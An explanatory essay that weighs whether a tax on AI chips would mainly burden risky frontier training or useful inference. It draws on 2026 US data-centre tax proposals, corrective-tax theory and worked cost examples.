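# Whether a tax on AI chips falls on risky training or on beneficial inference

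## How a tax on AI chips works and what the chips do

A tax on AI chips, or chip tax, is an excise tax that a government charges once on each AI chip, when a factory makes it or an importer brings it into the country. The tax is the same whether the chip is later used to help build a more powerful AI model, which some researchers regard as dangerous, or to run a model that answers a pharmacist's questions about dosages. Whether the tax would make AI safer therefore depends on which of these uses it would reduce, and whether that use is the one that causes the danger.

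### Training and inference

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centres. A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and running one consists almost entirely of multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip does many thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor can.

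Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights. In rough outline, a chip training a language model runs a passage of text through the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then compares the prediction with the token that really came next to measure the error. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

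Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The weights stay fixed, and the chip performs only the forward pass, which takes in text and produces a token. That token is then added to the input for the next one.

By a common rule of thumb, the forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass about four more. A model with 100 billion weights thus needs about 600 billion operations per token in training and 200 billion in inference. Both jobs use the same multiplications and additions, so a standard data-centre GPU can do either. A company can finish a training run on Wednesday and use the same machines to serve customers with a released model on Thursday. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible taxes, describes GPUs as necessary both for training and for every query that a user submits. However,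 training a large model takes thousands of chips with very fast links between them, while inference can run on smaller groups, and some manufacturers sell chips meant mainly for inference.

### Excise taxes and corrective taxes

An excise tax applies to a particular good, service or activity, whereas a general sales tax covers most of what people buy. Taxes on tobacco, gambling and carbon emissions are common examples. The rate can be a fixed sum per unit or a percentage of the price. The firm that pays the tax does not necessarily bear the burden. A chip importer, for example, may recover some or all of the tax by charging customers higher prices. Economists call the final distribution of the burden the tax's incidence.

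Tax authorities prefer to collect excise taxes early in the supply chain, where there are few firms to monitor. The United States, for example, collects its federal petrol tax mostly from fuel companies, as the fuel leaves a refinery or storage terminal, rather than from millions of drivers. AI chips suit this approach well because a handful of companies design most of them, each chip is a physical object worth thousands of dollars, and customs officers already record what crosses the border. Tax is harder to collect once a chip is installed, since it may be in another country and its owner may rent it by the hour to customers who have no contact with the tax office. Faivre and Cen warn that mobile and intangible activities are especially hard to tax, whereas a chip arriving at a port is tangible. The drawback of taxing chips at the port is that nobody there knows how they will be used, and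 often the importer does not know either.

Some excise taxes exist only to raise money, while others are meant to correct for external costs, which are harms, or risks of harm, to people other than the buyer and the seller. Corrective taxes are also called Pigouvian, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. A factory that fills a town with smoke does not pay for the laundry or the lung disease, so it sells its goods too cheaply and makes too many of them. If each unit is taxed at the external cost of making one more, the factory produces an extra unit only if a customer values it at more than its full cost, including the harm from the smoke.

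A corrective tax should equal the cost an activity imposes on others, so a single rate on AI chips cannot fit both training and inference if their external costs differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of training on one chip imposes an expected cost of 60 cents on the rest of the world through added risk, and an hour of inference imposes 5 cents. A single rate of 33 cents an hour would be too low for training and far too high for inference. A single rate would work if the two external costs were about equal. Faivre and Cen write that a tax on a poor proxy for harm leaves harmful activity too cheap or makes useful activity too expensive. They also note that the external cost is often hard to estimate and that a tax does not forbid anything. A company can pay the tax and continue if the activity stays profitable.

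### What a chip tax adds to an hour of computing

An illustrative example shows the size of the charge. The prices in it are round assumptions, and real ones vary with the model of chip and the length of the rental contract. Take a chip that costs $40,000, lasts four years and is busy 70 per cent of the time. Four years contain 35,040 hours, so the chip does about 24,500 hours of work. A 20 per cent tax comes to $8,000. Spread over those hours, that is

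$8,000 ÷ 24,500 hours ≈ $0.33 an hour.

If the chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the tax equals 13 per cent of the rental price. The share is below 20 per cent because only about $1.63 of the rent pays for the chip itself. The rest covers electricity, buildings, staff and profit.

If a developer uses 100,000 chip-hours to train a model, and a hospital group uses 100,000 chip-hours on the same equipment to summarise patients' records, each job carries about $33,000 of tax, regardless of its purpose. The owner saves no tax by moving a chip from one job to the other, because the $8,000 is paid before the chip is switched on.

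The hourly charge varies with how much the chip is used. It rises to 46 cents at 50 per cent use and falls to 25 cents at 90 per cent. A service whose machines stand idle at night would therefore pay more tax per useful hour than one that runs them around the clock. This difference comes from scheduling and is unrelated to risk.

### Proposals in the United States in 2026

American politicians proposed several AI taxes in 2026, most of them aimed at data centres. One way to compare these taxes is by how much each would charge per chip-hour.

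The most detailed proposal comes from Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee. In August the committee's Democratic staff published a white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, which sets out an excise tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators at a "low single-digit rate". Gross receipts are sales before any deduction for costs. At an assumed 3 per cent, the tax on the chip in the example would be 7.5 cents an hour, less than a quarter of the chip tax. Even a low rate on receipts can take a large share of profit. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, an analysis by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson for the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, points out that a 4 per cent tax on receipts can take 40 per cent or even 200 per cent of a firm's net income, depending on its expenses. The first figure corresponds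 to a firm that makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, the second to one that makes 2 cents.

Many AI companies own the data centres they use, which makes a tax on receipts hard to apply. A developer that trains a model on its own chips sells nothing by doing so, so there are no receipts to tax. Wyden's staff propose a "deemed minimum" to address this. For the largest operators, with data-centre assets above perhaps $25 billion, the government would add up part of the cost of the equipment, the year's running expenses and a profit margin, and would tax that sum if it exceeded actual receipts. The same rule would apply to a data centre that devotes more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. The tax would then cover both training inside a big developer and the inference that the developer runs for itself. The white paper mentions training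 and inference together, as sources of demand for data centres, and does not treat them separately.

Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October that would also withdraw several existing tax breaks from data centres, including research and development credits, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Research credits reward development work rather than serving customers, so withdrawing them could burden training more than inference. This would be a side effect, as the plan's stated purpose is to raise money for displaced workers.

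Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* in July. Instead of imposing an excise tax, it would stop the owners of AI data centres from using bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable income in the first year. At the 21 per cent corporate tax rate, that deduction is worth $8,400 on a $40,000 chip. Without bonus depreciation, the owner still gets the $8,400, but over several years. If the deductions come in five equal yearly parts and the owner discounts future money at 7 per cent a year, the delay costs about $1,030, or 4 cents per chip-hour. Because the deductions are only delayed, the government would collect more tax at first and less later. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 and lose $1.1 billion in 2036, for a total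 gain of $29.9 billion over the ten years.

Warner's bill needs a test for what counts as AI. It covers a data centre "at least 20 percent of which is used for developing or operating artificial intelligence", unless the building holds one of the two highest ratings under the LEED environmental standard. "Developing or operating" counts training and inference together, so a site that gives 12 per cent of its capacity to training and 10 per cent to inference would pass the threshold, though neither use would reach it alone. Lautz and colleagues add that the bill does not explain how to determine the 20 per cent. Floor space, electricity and chip-hours could each give a different answer. To estimate the revenue, Lautz and colleagues had to guess what share of data centres would meet the test, and their guesses range from 35 to 70 per cent.

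In *Time* magazine in May, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, a House bill from August, would set such a tax at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for any data centre with a capacity above 1 megawatt. Assuming a chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, the tax would be 1.5 cents an hour, about one-twentieth of the charge in the chip-tax example. The rate is the same whether the energy goes into training or into answering questions.

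In *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, lists ten data-centre taxes and two chip taxes: a "computer equipment tax" and an "AI chip tariff or export fee". Data-centre operators would pay in some cases and chip importers or exporters in others. Both chip taxes are defined by the type of equipment rather than its use, although a tariff can exempt particular uses. Such an export fee already had a precedent. Kritik Bakış's *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025) cites a 15 per cent American charge on sales of certain AI chips to China, legally an export control, as a working model for a tax on AI's inputs.

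Republicans have also proposed taxes, based on where a data centre is located and who subsidises it. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio proposed a federal tax equal to the value of any incentive a data centre receives from a state or local government (Bramwell, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). In November, President Trump announced a plan to tax American companies that build data centres abroad (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*).

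None of these plans sets different rates for training and inference, and for most of their purposes there is no reason to. A data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills by drawing power, and each megawatt has the same effect whatever the chips are computing, so a single rate is right for that harm. A single rate is doubtful when the harm is the risk from more capable AI, because some hours of computing may add more to that risk than others.

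### The question and the three positions

The question is whether a tax on AI chips would fall on the computing that creates serious risk or mostly on computing that benefits people. One position is to tax every chip alike, either because both uses add to the risk or because no tax office could reliably tell them apart. A second is not to tax chips at all. Ostertag (2026) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that taxing computing power would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad while doing little to protect workers. A third is to tax one use directly instead of the chips, with a training-run tax on the computation used to train large models or a token tax on the text that customers buy. The choice depends partly on how much computing goes to training, whether an outsider can distinguish training from inference, and whether inference is as harmless as the phrase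 "beneficial inference" implies. It also depends on what the tax would cost users and whether exemptions or rebates could turn a tax on all chips into a tax on training.

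## The case for taxing every AI chip at the same rate

A government that wanted to slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, could tax every AI chip at the same rate, regardless of its use. Hardly anyone has argued for this at length. The broader idea of taxing computing power became popular in 2026, and the economist Anton Korinek told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had gone mainstream within about three months (quoted in Albrecht, 2026, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*). But most of its supporters worry about jobs and public finances. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, sees a compute tax as a way to slow automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group that opposes new AI taxes. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants the revenue paid directly to ordinary people, according to the trade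 publication PYMNTS. A House bill would tax tokens or revenue to fund jobs (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Bayesian Investor's blog post *Compute Tax* (2026) defends a temporary GPU tax to keep governments solvent after a sudden loss of jobs, and counts slower adoption as a "minor bonus".

A few writers connect a chip tax with the danger from frontier models, mostly in passing. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs should pay for safety research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, prefers a tax on training runs but mentions a GPU tax as another option, which would also help the government track the hardware. In the comments on *Updating my AI timelines*, a forum post from December 2022, one reader named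 taxes or limits on GPUs as the main route to regulating AI. Sammet and Wale, in *Data Taxation*, proposed a tax explicitly meant to slow AI, but on training data. The case below is therefore a reconstruction from points that these writers and researchers on computing policy have made separately.

### The argument

1. Developers who speed up frontier AI put other people at risk and bear only part of that risk themselves.
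2. Frontier training takes large numbers of AI chips, and developers can move almost any chip to it, so the total stock of chips limits how much they can train.
3. Running models also adds to capability and risk, so inference should not escape the tax.
4. AI chips are easy to count and come from few makers, so a tax on them is cheap to collect.
5. Every exemption creates a boundary that the tax office has to police.

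Therefore a government that wants to slow frontier development should tax every AI chip at the same rate.

The first premise is the usual ground for a corrective tax, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models it. Three labs race through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would destroy what all three have at stake, but each lab weighs only its own potential loss from the danger it adds. In the paper's scenario, which is not a forecast, the period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. The model also supports a measure that binds every lab, as a tax would within the taxing jurisdiction, because when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

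The labs race partly because they do not pay for the danger they impose on others, but they also compete for a commercial prize. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75 per cent, competition for the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. A tax that matched only the danger to others would leave this competition in place.

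The right rate could also be far higher than any now being discussed. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so Jones reasons that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. If the $8,000 tax from the earlier example fell on an illustrative 20 million chips, it would raise $160 billion, or about $470 for each of 340 million Americans. At Jones's valuation, a tax of that size would be justified by an added risk of death of about 1 in 21,000. If the chips added a full percentage point to the risk of death, the matching tax would be $1.7 million per chip, more than 40 times the price, which would in effect be a ban. Someone who believes the risk is that large has little reason to choose a 20 per cent tax, except as a first step.

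### Collecting the tax

The argument from easy collection comes from compute governance, the study of how governments can steer AI through its hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, claimed four properties for computing:

- **Detectable.** Large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling.
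- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and read their speed and memory from the specifications.
- **Supplied by few firms.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU designs.

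For a tax at the factory or the port, the last two matter most, because the tax office never has to find the data centre. Faivre and Cen add that firms already know how to file taxes, governments already audit them, and a tax on something measurable avoids the dispute over what counts as AI. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other regulation needs enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

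The four properties have held up unevenly since 2024. Supply is still concentrated. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) put TSMC's share of advanced chips at 90 per cent in January. Excludability looks weaker. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but the Chinese military buys and deploys American chips, according to the Center for AI Safety's campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. Smugglers who can get round an export ban could probably get round a tax too, but supplying a frontier developer in the taxing country would require smuggling on a far larger scale.

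The capability that a given number of chips represents has also changed. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue that American export rules pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and that one of them, DeepSeek, matched frontier models at a fraction of the training and inference cost. A tax that made chips more expensive would give developers the same incentive. The tax office could still count the chips exactly, but each chip would provide more capability than before. Sastry and colleagues had already listed progress in algorithms among the limits of their approach.

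### Whether fewer chips mean less training

Sastry and colleagues point out that a quota, a legal limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year, would cap the computing power available for AI progress, because nobody can train a model on chips that were never made. A tax works less directly, by making some chip purchases unprofitable.

The ceiling matters for inference chips too because developers can reassign them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. If the government taxed only the chips that buyers declared for training, a developer could buy untaxed chips to serve customers and later use them for training. Reassignment has limits, and Anthropic warns in the same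 filing that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

But if developers can move chips into training, they can also protect training from the tax. Gan's reference case gives 50 per cent of computing to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Suppose a tax left a developer with 80 chips instead of 100. It could keep all 50 research chips and cut safety and customers together from 50 chips to 30. The tax would then reduce useful services by up to 40 per cent without reducing capability research. Whether developers would do this depends on what each use earns them, but a developer that expects to win a race by training faster has a strong reason to protect training. The ease of moving chips is therefore a good argument against exempting inference hardware, but it does not show that a uniform tax would reduce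 training.

Even if developers cut every use in proportion, the delay is modest in Gan's model, because computing doubles every six months and quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress. Halving research computing throughout the takeoff period extends it from 18 months to 22.1. For a 20 per cent cut, Gan's formula gives about 19.3 months. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 per cent, those extra five or six weeks would lower it to about 72 per cent. A reduction of three percentage points would be a large benefit if the scenario is right, but most of the danger would remain.

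### Inference and exemptions

A uniform rate is easier to defend if inference carries some of the risk. Felipe Calero (2026) notes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that customers' payments finance the next round of research, so a tax that cuts sales also indirectly slows capability growth. Developers also use inference to produce training data and assist their research. Gan's model assumes that half the danger comes from having capable models in use and half from training stronger ones. In that model, though, the danger from use grows with each month a capable model runs, regardless of how many questions it answers, so taxing the questions would not reduce it. Some inference does add to the risk, but a single rate requires inference and training to be roughly equally harmful.

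The duty that the United States imposed on certain advanced chips in January 2026 illustrates the fifth premise. Reason reports that the order exempts nearly every conceivable domestic use, including American data centres, research and development, startups, consumer products and the public sector. To apply these exemptions, customs officers have to rely on what importers tell them about how the chips will be used. A uniform tax would still have to distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors, but that is easier to police than a distinction between uses, because officers can check a chip's speed and memory when it arrives. Calero, who would rather tax the computing that companies use for research and development, concedes that a dishonest lab could label research as inference.

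### A later curve or a slower one

One objection is that the tax would postpone the growth of AI computing without slowing it, even if the tax is easy to collect and training bears its full share. This is because AI computing grows exponentially, while the tax raises prices only once. A commenter on *Updating my AI timelines* estimated that a worldwide 100 per cent tax on GPUs and other AI chips would delay advanced AI by only months.

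The arithmetic is short. Suppose buyers' budgets grow as they would have without the tax, and buyers bear the whole tax. At a tax rate τ, each dollar buys 1/(1 + τ) as much computing as before. If computing doubles every D months, the delay is

delay = D × log₂(1 + τ).

If computing power doubles every six months, a 100 per cent tax sets it back by six months and a 20 per cent tax by 1.6 months. After that, it grows at its old rate. The full delay takes time to appear, because the tax does not apply to chips already in use. Under the 100 per cent tax, and ignoring chips that wear out, the stock of computing power would be about two and a half months behind its old path after half a year and five months behind after a year and a half. Better algorithms shorten the delay in capability further, although another commenter pointed out that developers need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage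 would slow algorithmic progress too.

The difference between postponing and slowing matters, according to Calero, because safety work is most productive in a "critical window", when models are close enough to dangerous capabilities for researchers to study the problem but have not yet reached them. A constant tax that begins years earlier moves the start and end of the window by about the same amount, so researchers get no more time inside it. The extra weeks in Gan's model come from a cut that takes effect on the first day of the takeoff period without delaying its start. A chip tax could hardly be timed that well, since it affects only new chips and works gradually.

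One reply is that even a few months' delay would help, especially with work that does not depend on having the latest models, such as writing laws or securing data centres. A better reply is that the assumption about budgets may be wrong. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months, while the computing a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from higher spending. If a lasting tax made investors expect lower returns, spending might grow more slowly, and the tax would then slow the growth in computing as well as delay it. Calero adds that several years of weaker demand could slow hardware progress, because chipmakers improve by producing at scale. Neither Calero nor Sastry and colleagues estimate how large these effects would be for a chip tax.

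A government could also raise the rate every year. To stretch the doubling time from six months to twelve, with budgets growing as before, the price including tax would have to double annually. The rate would be 100 per cent after one year, 300 per cent after two and 700 per cent after three. Long before then, smuggling chips and moving data centres abroad would become very profitable. A production quota would limit the growth of computing directly, so the government would not have to guess how buyers respond to price. But Sastry and colleagues expect a quota to make computing more expensive, discourage investment in chip factories and provoke lasting opposition from powerful firms.

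## The case against taxing AI chips

Most critics of AI taxes accept that a tax on computing would reduce it. Albrecht, an economist, even grants that anyone who simply wants less AI might find such a tax sensible. The critics object that too much would be lost, because useful products would never be made and investment would go abroad. But nearly all of them are answering people who want to protect jobs or replace lost tax revenue, and some of their arguments fail against a tax meant to reduce the danger from frontier models.

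### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

The main theoretical objection comes from *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), in which Diamond and Mirrlees asked how a government should raise and redistribute money when it cannot set a lump-sum tax to suit each person's circumstances. They concluded that it should tax what consumers buy and leave sales between firms untaxed. Critics count computing power among intermediate goods, which are goods that firms buy to make other goods.

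In an example with invented numbers, a company prepares tax returns for households in a competitive market, where the price just covers the cost. It can do a batch of returns mostly by computer or with more staff. The chip tax adds 33 cents an hour, as in the earlier example.

| Per batch | Mostly computing | More staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 100 | 40 |
| Computing at $2.50 an hour | $250 | $100 |
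| Staff | $50 | $215 |
| Cost before tax | $300 | $315 |
| Chip tax | $33 | $13.20 |
| Cost after tax | $333 | $328.20 |

Without the tax, the company relies on computing and charges $300. With it, the company switches to more staff, because the batch then costs $328.20 rather than $333. The government collects $13.20, but the batch now uses $315 worth of labour and computing instead of $300, and households get nothing for the extra $15. If the government had instead charged $13.20 on the finished batch, the company would have kept the cheaper method. The government would have raised the same revenue, and households would have paid $313.20, which is $15 less.

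Diamond and Mirrlees prove the general result by contradiction. They assume that firms still waste resources under the best possible tax system, so that the economy could make more of everything with the same labour and materials. The government could then slightly lower the price of something that people buy but never sell, such as electricity, which would help some people and harm nobody. Demand would change only a little, and the economy would have enough slack to meet it, so the original system was not the best possible one. A tax on sales between firms causes this kind of waste because the buyer pays more for an input than the seller receives, so the two firms value it differently relative to other inputs. The best system therefore has no such tax.

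Albrecht applies this to computing, an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) reach a similar conclusion for as long as people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. They would tax AI services when households buy them and exempt business use. Critics often quote *Future tax policy*, a shorter Brookings piece on the same research, which likens a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

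Albrecht also warns that a compute tax would compound as it passed through the supply chain. This objection is stronger against a tax on receipts, which the government can charge again each time one firm sells to another. A chip tax applies only once, and in the example it adds at most 11 per cent to the price of a batch.

### What the result assumes

Diamond and Mirrlees call the absence of profits a critical assumption. When firms earn no profit, a tax on their inputs must be passed on to consumers in higher prices, so a tax on final sales can always replace it. When firms do earn profits, part of the tax may come out of those instead. Nvidia dominates its market and does not fit the assumption. *Imperfect Competition and the Taxation of Intermediate Goods* (Myles 1989) describes cases in which input taxes raise welfare when competition is weak, though the result depends on returns to scale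 and on how firms can combine their inputs. A dominant seller may already sell too few chips at too high a price, and a chip tax could make that worse. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a tax on the chipmaker's monopoly profits would raise money without this drawback.

The theory also assumes that the government can tax everything consumers buy, at any rate it chooses. The United States has no federal sales tax or value-added tax, and a free chatbot has no price to tax. The theory also leaves out the cost of collection, which is where a chip tax does best. *Optimal Tax with Costly Admin* quotes Diamond and Mirrlees acknowledging that they left out limits on communication, calculation and administration, and that these limits restrict how directly anyone can apply their results.

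Their paper also covers import taxes. A country too small to affect world prices should put no tariff on intermediate goods, but a country that can affect those prices should impose one. The United States may buy enough AI chips to have some effect on their world price, in which case foreign suppliers would bear part of the tax.

### When an input harms other people

For frontier risk, the most important assumption is that production does not directly harm outsiders. *Some principles for corrective taxation of externalities in a second-best world* (Murty, 2018) lists this as one of the three key assumptions behind the result. Without it, the best tax system includes taxes on harmful inputs.

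Suppose that each chip-hour the tax-return company uses imposes 33 cents of expected harm on other people. The full cost of a batch is then $333 with the computing method and $328.20 with more staff, so the switch to more staff, which looked wasteful, saves society $4.80. But if each chip-hour does only 5 cents of harm, the full costs are $305 and $317, and the same tax causes a switch that wastes $12 a batch. A corrective tax therefore avoids the objection only to the extent that its rate matches the harm. If inference is nearly harmless, a uniform chip tax still causes the waste that Diamond and Mirrlees described, in every business that uses AI.

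Calthrop (2003), in *On Green Production Taxes*, gives the rule as a formula. When the government has set its other taxes as well as it can, the best tax on a harmful input is

tax = γ / λ,

where γ is the harm from one more unit and λ is the loss of welfare from raising one more dollar through other taxes. With no harm, the formula gives zero, as Diamond and Mirrlees found. If an hour of training does 60 cents of harm and each extra dollar of revenue costs the public $1.20, the tax should be 50 cents. Calthrop also shows that raising a tax that is still below this level improves welfare if the government uses the money to cut whichever other tax does the most damage per dollar.

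Economists who accept the 1971 result generally accept the exception. Mirrlees later chaired a review of the British tax system, whose guideline was to tax only final consumption, according to Adam's *Indirect and environmental taxation*. Adam counts green taxes among the few good reasons to tax some goods more than others. The review also proposed consistent taxes on greenhouse gases and traffic congestion, according to slides from the Institute for Fiscal Studies.

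Murty's analysis also allows a government to tax something further up the supply chain if the harmful product cannot be made without it, as cigarettes cannot be made without tobacco. The best theoretical argument for a chip tax is that frontier training likewise requires chips. But most tobacco ends up in a harmful product, whereas chips have many other uses. Murty adds that firms should get no refund of a corrective tax, since a refund would defeat its purpose. Korinek and Lockwood, who analyze taxes for raising revenue, give almost the opposite advice. They recommend that any compute tax exempt AI development, which is the activity that a tax on frontier risk is meant to reduce. Their first footnote sets aside taxes that correct for harm, including existential risk.

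Albrecht considers corrective taxes and suggests the right rate might be negative. Chipmakers learn by producing, which makes later chips cheaper for everyone, and a technology with many uses leads to inventions whose value the technology's makers never collect. Albrecht has doubts about both effects and notes that Nvidia may keep most of the benefit from what it learns. If the benefits are real, they reduce the tax but don't remove the case for it. For example, if a chip causes 60 cents of harm and 20 cents of benefit that chipmakers aren't paid for, the net harm is still 40 cents.

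Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* accepts that taxes on cigarettes and carbon can reduce harmful activity, but argues that computing is not a vice. The harm it discusses is mainly job loss, which it weighs against advances in medicine and engineering. The contrast with cigarettes also applies to frontier risk, as an argument against taxing every use of computing at the same rate, but it is weaker against a tax only on dangerous training.

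### Taxing an investment before it pays

Chips are also capital, meaning equipment that a firm buys now in the hope of earning money later. Albrecht cites a second well-known result in tax theory, associated with the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, as a reason not to tax capital at all. Investors buy chips only if they expect at least the return they could get elsewhere. A tax lowers the return on chips, so investors buy fewer until rents rise enough to cover the tax. The burden then passes to the people who use the chips and, Albrecht argues, to workers, who earn less when they have less equipment to work with.

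Korinek and Lockwood share this objection for the near future, but would favour a tax if autonomous AI systems came to own much of the economy's capital and used it for their own purposes. In their simplest model, the government should then tax that capital at the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year.

The Cato Institute criticises Senator Wyden's proposed tax on data-centre receipts, which could take much of a firm's profit even at a low rate. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, gives the extreme case of an illustrative data centre in Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80 per cent of profit and a 3 per cent tax on revenue would take the rest. Michel also objects more broadly that the tax falls on investments before anyone knows whether they will succeed. This objection applies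 more strongly to a chip tax, because the owner pays it before making any sales.

This argument is sound for revenue but has little bearing on risk. A tax on profits would not apply to a developer that loses money, even though it can train a dangerous model as easily as a profitable one can.

A chip tax might also do little damage to the wider economy, at least at low rates. Lautz and colleagues estimate that Senator Warner's bill, which would delay deductions for AI data centres, would shrink the American economy by less than 0.05 per cent in the long run. A 20 per cent chip tax would probably do more harm, since it costs about eight times as much per chip-hour in the earlier example.

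### Slowing AI or raising money

A tax can hardly achieve both of its supporters' aims, reducing the use of AI and raising money, according to Gordon and Patel in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 post for the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, so it can raise a lot of money only if people carry on much as before.

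In this illustrative example, a country spends $300 billion a year on AI chips, purchases fall by 1 per cent of their original level for each percentage point of tax, and the seller's price stays the same. The last column shows what the country loses because buyers give up chips that were worth more to them than they cost to make, before counting any harm avoided.

| Tax rate | Fall in purchases | Revenue | Loss from forgone purchases |
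|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $27 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 20% | 20% | $48 billion | $6 billion |
| 50% | 50% | $75 billion | $37.5 billion |
| 80% | 80% | $48 billion | $96 billion |

Rates of 20 and 80 per cent raise the same amount, but the higher one cuts purchases four times as much. In this example, increasing the rate up to 50 per cent both raises more money and reduces purchases further. Above 50 per cent, a higher rate still reduces purchases but raises less money, so the two aims conflict when a government wants a large reduction. The last column illustrates another of Albrecht's points, that the loss grows with the square of the rate, so doubling the tax from 10 to 20 per cent quadruples the loss.

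For a government concerned only with frontier risk, the conflict is not an objection. Low revenue would be a sign that the tax was working, and the government would subtract the harm avoided from the loss in the last column. Gordon and Patel complain that a tax on training computation discourages the training that makes models better, but such a government would want that effect. The conflict does matter if the tax is also meant to pay for something, such as the safety research that Jones suggested funding from a GPU tax.

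Critics also doubt that an AI tax could raise enough revenue to matter. Gordon and Patel cite forecasts in which federal debt rises from 101 per cent of national output to 126 per cent by 2056 even if AI boosts growth strongly, and argue that a narrow tax would not change that course. The closest available figure for hardware is from CCIA, an association of technology companies that opposes a wider chip tariff. Its *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) puts the tariff's cost to the United States at about $180 billion a year. If the Treasury received all of that, federal revenue would rise by less than 4 per cent. This is a reason not to rely on a chip tax to replace income tax, but it doesn't affect whether the tax would reduce risk.

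### Moving abroad

The critics' most serious argument against a chip tax aimed at risk is that AI investment and training would move abroad. Ostertag contends that an American tax would not slow AI worldwide and would only send investment elsewhere, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that are already attracting data centres or trying to. Albrecht expects training runs to go to Canada or the Gulf. Ostertag is responding to people who want to give workers time to adjust, but the argument applies just as well to safety.

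A tax collected at import doesn't apply to chips that never enter the country. If the tax were $8,000 a chip, a developer would save $800 million by building a 100,000-chip site in a country without it. Training is probably easier to move abroad than inference, since no customer is waiting for a reply. The tax could then fall mostly on inference, while the riskiest training escaped it.

Relocation would end some harms. For example, a data centre that moves to Brazil no longer raises electricity bills in Virginia. But the danger from a frontier model does not depend on where the developer trained it, so moving a training run abroad makes Americans no safer and may put the run beyond the reach of American inspectors.

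Even so, Ostertag goes too far in claiming that a tax would have no effect on global development. Moving abroad takes time and a large supply of power, and American export controls limit where the most advanced chips can go. Some developers would stay and buy fewer chips. Ostertag gives no estimate of how many would leave. The tax on foreign data centres that President Trump announced in November could close part of the gap for American companies, but not for their foreign rivals.

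### What the critics would do instead

The critics do have alternatives, but they are remedies for the problems that each of them set out to discuss.

| Critic | Tax they oppose | Problem they discuss | What they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostertag | Compute tax | Job losses, shrinking tax base | Worker training, better unemployment insurance |
| Albrecht | Compute tax | Automation | Ending the tax code's bias against labour |
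| Gordon and Patel | Taxes specific to AI | Job losses, public debt | Heavier taxes on income from capital |
| Michel | Tax on data-centre receipts | Taxing the gains from AI | Existing taxes on profits and capital gains |
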